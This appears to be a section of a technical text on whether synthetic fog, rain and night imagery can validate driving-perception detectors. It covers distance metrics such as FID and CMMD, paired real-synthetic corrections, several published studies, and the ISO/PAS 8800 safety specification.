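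## Whether synthetic data can show that a gap is closed

After retraining a detector on synthetic fog, engineers have to show that it now works in fog. The obvious test is to run it on real foggy images, but engineers usually make synthetic ones because real ones are scarce. *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) states that this shortage often makes synthetic data necessary for safety validation as well as training. *SSP* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic and simulated tests to screen driving models, but doesn't claim that such tests can replace physical ones.

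### Testing on the fog used in training

Suppose a program adds fog that is always neutral grey and equally thick everywhere. A detector trained on its images can learn features of all fog, such as the faint outlines of distant cars, along with quirks of the program, such as a fixed relation between contrast and distance. Both raise its score on a test set from the same program, so a high score doesn't show that the detector works in real fog. The test set also repeats the training set's label errors. If the program leaves boxes on cars that the fog has hidden, a detector that has learned to guess at hidden cars scores higher.

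After training on synthetic fog, Mohamed and Huang's detector did better in the same program's fog but not in real fog. What a pass proves therefore depends on how often a detector that still fails in real fog would pass as well. Suppose engineers initially think it equally likely that the gap is open or closed, and a repaired detector passes 95% of the time. If an unrepaired one passes 60% of the time because it knows the generator, Bayes' rule gives

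P(closed | pass) = 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 61%

If the unrepaired detector passes a less familiar test only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the gap is closed to 83%. Failing either test is strong evidence that the gap remains, lowering that probability to 11% for the more familiar test and 6% for the less familiar one.

### A second generator and a few real images

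One remedy is to test with a generator that was not used in training, for example by training on computed fog and testing on fog from a video model. A shortcut that works only on computed fog then gives the network no advantage. Mintun and colleagues made a similar change of test and found that the gain from training with patches of noise was narrow. Two generators can still share a fault. Both may leave out drops on the lens, or rely on distance estimates that are wrong at the same glass surfaces.

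Engineers can also correct the synthetic score with a few real images. They need the same objects in real fog and in its imitation. In a fog chamber, they could photograph a scene in clear air, add synthetic fog to the photograph, and then fill the chamber with real fog. Let r be 1 if the detector misses an object in real fog and 0 if it finds it, and let s be the same for synthetic fog. The corrected miss rate is

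average of s over all synthetic images + average of (r − s) over the pairs

Suppose the detector misses 24% of 10,000 pedestrians in synthetic fog. Among 100 pairs of real and synthetic versions, it misses 8 pedestrians only in real fog and 2 only in synthetic fog. Adding the 6-point difference gives an estimated miss rate of 30% in real fog. The standard error is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.6 for a test on the 100 real pedestrians alone, so the synthetic images reduce the error about as much as 110 more real pedestrians would. If the detector's results differed between the two versions in more than about a fifth of the pairs, using the synthetic score would make the estimate less certain than the real test alone.

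This correction is valid for only one detector. Retraining on the same synthetic fog may lower s without lowering r, so engineers have to measure the difference again after each round of retraining to avoid reintroducing the circularity.

### Measuring the distance between real and synthetic images

Engineers who have real foggy images without labels can still measure how closely their synthetic images resemble them. The earlier formula for the Fréchet inception distance (FID) covered a single feature. The full version combines all the features from a layer of a pretrained network called Inception:

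FID = |μ − μ′|² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

Here μ and μ′ list the average of each feature in the two sets. The covariance matrices Σ and Σ′ record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

Two different sets of images can have an FID of zero. Suppose a single feature measures the strength of rain, and half the real images have the value −1 (drizzle) and half +1 (downpour). Among the synthetic images, three quarters have the value 0, an eighth −2 and an eighth +2. Both sets have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the FID is zero even though they have no value in common.

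CMMD, a newer measure, avoids this by comparing images in pairs. It applies a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to features from CLIP, the network that places images and sentences in the same space. Apart from a constant factor, it is

CMMD = avg k(x, x′) + avg k(y, y′) − 2 · avg k(x, y), with k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2w²)

where x and x′ are real images and y and y′ synthetic ones. The similarity k is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by w. In the rain example with w = 1, the result is 0.57 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.53, or about 0.15, so CMMD detects the difference. It also needs fewer images. Assion and colleagues had only 43 foggy images from BDD100K, too few for a stable FID, but could still compute CMMD.

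### Using distance to choose training images

For their dataset, A-BDD, Assion and colleagues applied seven effects, such as dense fog, puddles and sun glare, at five strengths each to 1,820 daytime photographs from BDD100K, making 35 versions. They made 15 more versions with Albumentations, the library of simple image effects. The table gives the FID between several sets and real rainy images from BDD100K. The figures are rough because FID also depends on the number of images.

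| Image set | FID to real BDD100K rain |
|---|---|
| Real rain from BDD100K | 60.5 |
| A-BDD, wet street and lens drops, strength 4 | 62.0 |
| Real overcast images | 64.9 |
| Real clear images | 73.6 |
| A-BDD, rain streaks | 76.7–87.0 |
| Albumentations, rain | 84.5–175.8 |

Even two sets of real rain images do not have an FID near zero, so engineers need the distance between such sets as a baseline. The best A-BDD set comes close to this baseline. But distances to another dataset, *ACDC*, were much larger, and the change of dataset affected FID more than rain did. The 35 sets had an average FID of 74 to BDD100K rain and 129 to *ACDC* rain, whereas clear *ACDC* images were only 84 from the rainy images in the same dataset.

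The team then tested whether the distance could predict which images would be useful for training. They took a network trained on BDD100K to label every pixel, fine-tuned a copy on each altered set, and tested all the copies on real rain from *ACDC*. On a scale of 0 to 100, the mIoU rose from 50.7 to at most 52.1, which was reached with a set of rain streaks. Across the 35 A-BDD sets, the correlation between distance and mIoU was −0.77 for FID and −0.53 for CMMD, so sets closer to real rain tended to give better results.

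Most of this correlation comes from a few sets with very high FIDs that made performance worse, such as the strongest fog. Among the 26 sets with an FID below 130, the published figures give a slightly positive correlation of about 0.2. Engineers could therefore use FID to discard bad sets, but not to choose the best of the rest. The gains are also uncertain, because the team used the same real images to choose the best of 30 training epochs for each copy and did not fine-tune a copy on the unaltered photographs for comparison.

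### When a small distance does not make a good test

A useful synthetic test set gives a detector roughly the score it would get in the real condition, or at least ranks detectors in the same order. FID and CMMD compare whole sets of images without using the labels or the detector's errors, so they do not measure this. Erasing a labeled pedestrian from a street scene hardly changes the image's features, but it makes the test score wrong because the label remains.

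An engineer who chooses test images by FID alone might also pick weather that is too mild, such as overcast streets as a test for rain. Real overcast images with no rain had a smaller FID to BDD100K's rainy images than any of the A-BDD sets with rain streaks did. Assion and colleagues explain that many rainy images in BDD100K show little more than small puddles.

It is also not enough for a network to recognise the weather in synthetic images. The team trained a classifier on real photographs to distinguish fog, rain, snow and sun, and it correctly labelled 78.5% of selected *ACDC* images. It labelled over 95% of the images in A-BDD's three strongest combined rain sets as fog, and at most one image in each as rain. These sets include added fog, so a test named "heavy rain" might mostly measure performance in fog. The Albumentations set that the classifier most often labelled as rain was the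 worst of all 50 sets for fine-tuning, with an mIoU of 48.1.

To predict the classifier's labels, Assion and colleagues compared the distance to the intended condition, D₁, with the distances to the other three:

C = D₂/D₁ + D₃/D₁ + D₄/D₁ − 3

C is 0 if all four distances are equal and 3 if the intended condition is half as far away as the others. With CMMD as the distance, C had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of images labelled as rain and 0.96 with the number labelled as fog. A test set should therefore be closer to its intended condition than to any other, but this does not show that a detector would make the same mistakes on it.

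A distance between lidar scans can also mislead because a shift in position can raise it sharply. *Mind the domain gap* (Duc, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared real and simulated scans of the same streets in Ingolstadt, Germany. The simulated scans came from a virtual car driven through a three-dimensional city model based on the real scan, so a change of place could not explain any difference. The distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1, was only 0.09. Shifting the simulated points by about a metre raised it to 0.73.

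Yet a network trained only on simulated points reached an mIoU of 0.29 on real ones, compared with 0.45 after training on real points and 0.46 after training on half of each. The distance did not cover roads, trees, vehicles or pedestrians. The simulation contained no vehicles, so the network trained on it found none, while the network trained on real points scored 0.67 on them. On roads, the network trained on simulated points scored 0.55, compared with 0.93 for the one trained on real points.

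The figure of 0.09 also makes the match look closer than it was. When the team divided the scene into half-metre cubes, objects of the same class overlapped by only 29% on average. The team chose the constants that turn this overlap into a score, so the distance can rank simulations but has no absolute meaning. The study concerns training and includes no bad weather, but a distance used in testing would also fail to measure differences in any objects it leaves out.

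### A similar average with different errors

Xu, Souly and Brahma (*Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, 2021) directly tested whether generated images could replace real ones. They trained a YOLO detector on 3,511 daytime images of Californian motorways, then tested it on about 150 real night images and an equal number that CycleGAN had generated from daytime images. The training data included neither kind of night image, so the test was not circular.

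| Class | Objects, real night | Objects, generated night | mAP, real night | mAP, generated night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,055 | 996 | 0.189 | 0.392 |
| Trucks and buses | 227 | 180 | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Motorbikes | 12 | 21 | 0.294 | 0.119 |
| All | 2,294 | 1,197 | 0.205 | 0.188 |

The overall scores are close only because the errors cancel out. The generated images made the detector look twice as good at finding cars and less than half as good at finding trucks, buses and motorbikes. Xu and colleagues think this is because the generated scenes came from daytime traffic, which has a different mix of objects. Chance may also play a part, since there were so few motorbikes. Xu and colleagues call the results inconclusive about whether generated images alone can validate a detector.

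The same kind of image was useful for training. Adding 150 generated night images raised the score on real night images from 0.205 to 0.343, compared with 0.379 for 150 real ones. Adding 3,511 generated images raised it to 0.445. CycleGAN had been trained on 1,800 unlabelled pairs of day and night images from the same camera, which probably helped. A generated set can therefore have enough correct detail to improve a detector's performance at night but lack the mix of objects needed to measure that performance.

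In both real and generated night scenes, the detector sometimes labelled the lower half of a truck as a car, perhaps because headlights lit only that part. An engineer could have found this problem in the generated images and then looked for it in real ones.

### The same event in video, simulation and on a track

Paired scenes remove the difference in traffic that spoiled Xu and colleagues' comparison. Feng and colleagues extended pairing from single images to whole events. They started with two synthetic accident videos, one of a car cutting in and one of a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road. A vision-language model described the road layout, the participants' roles and movements, and the order in which they passed. People checked the descriptions. The team rebuilt each event in CARLA and then staged it on a closed test track.

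They accepted a version only if it kept the same layout, roles, direction of movement, type of conflict and passing order. Speeds and backgrounds could differ. To compare videos of different lengths, they expressed each moment as a share of the event's duration, so a conflict 4 seconds into a 10-second event occurs at 0.4.

The three models tested take driving video and output a description of the scene and a planned path. A combined score from 0 to 1 covers valid output, correct description, a suitable path and a timely response to risk. Averaged over both events and all three models, the score was 0.26 for synthetic video, 0.29 for simulation and 0.33 for the track. The order differed between events, as the models did best in simulation when the car cut in and best on the track in the crossing.

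The ranking of models matters more for proving that a model works. The table shows the results of applying the team's formula to their published results for the two stronger models.

| Event and model | Synthetic video | Simulation | Test track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in, OpenEMMA | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Cutting in, Alpamayo-R1 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Crossing, OpenEMMA | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
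| Crossing, Alpamayo-R1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Alpamayo-R1 scored higher than OpenEMMA in simulation for both events, but OpenEMMA did better on the track in both. Each score rests on only nine labelled moments in one version of the event, so chance could explain the reversal. Even so, matching the simulated events to the physical ones did not make the simulated test predict the physical result. Feng and colleagues did not test bad weather, where the simulation would also have to match the fog or rain.

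### What safety standards ask for

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It describes properties that developers can use to argue convincingly that a system poses no unreasonable risk. ISO's abstract of the draft lists data quality and completeness, verification and validation methods, and the evidence needed for the safety argument. The specification complements ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken.

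Under such a framework, a synthetic test is one piece of evidence, and developers still have to argue why it is relevant to real roads. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, which would include a learned weather generator. Developers who test with one therefore need their own grounds for trusting it.

Assion and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that synthetic data are suitable: the images look right to people, they resemble real ones to a network, and training on them improves performance in the real condition. None of these shows that a synthetic test gives the right score. Training on Xu and colleagues' synthetic night images improved detection in real night images, but testing on them gave inaccurate scores for every class. Justifying a synthetic test therefore also requires showing directly that the same detector makes similar errors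 in real and synthetic versions of the condition.

### The case for synthetic tests, and the reply

Synthetic data allows tests that are rarely possible with recordings. Engineers can lower the visibility from 300 to 50 metres in small steps, with everything else unchanged, and find where recall drops below its target. They can simulate a child stepping into the road in dense fog a thousand times without endangering anyone, and repeat the same test after every software update. They can also test many combinations of conditions that each need hundreds of images. Without synthetic data, most of these combinations would go untested.

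Critics can reply that a precise setting in a program does not make the test accurate. Synthetic fog with 100 metres of visibility may be only as hard for a detector as real fog with 150 metres, so the measured limit would be wrong even if the curve had the right shape. Adding more synthetic images does not correct this. In the earlier example with 10,000 synthetic pedestrians, the sampling error was 0.4 points, but the synthetic score was 6 points too low.

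Both arguments support using synthetic tests to look for failures and real tests to confirm that a gap is closed. If a detector fails in synthetic fog, engineers should investigate, provided the objects are still visible and the labels are correct. If it passes, it should then be tested in real fog. Engineers can use the synthetic results to choose which visibilities and scenes are most worth recording.

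Where a real test would be too dangerous, engineers can check the simulation against a few safer real tests. They could pull a dummy across a test track in real fog at one speed and visibility, then simulate the same run. If the detector reacts at about the same distance in both, the simulation becomes more credible for similar speeds and visibilities. The match is weaker evidence for conditions further from those tested.
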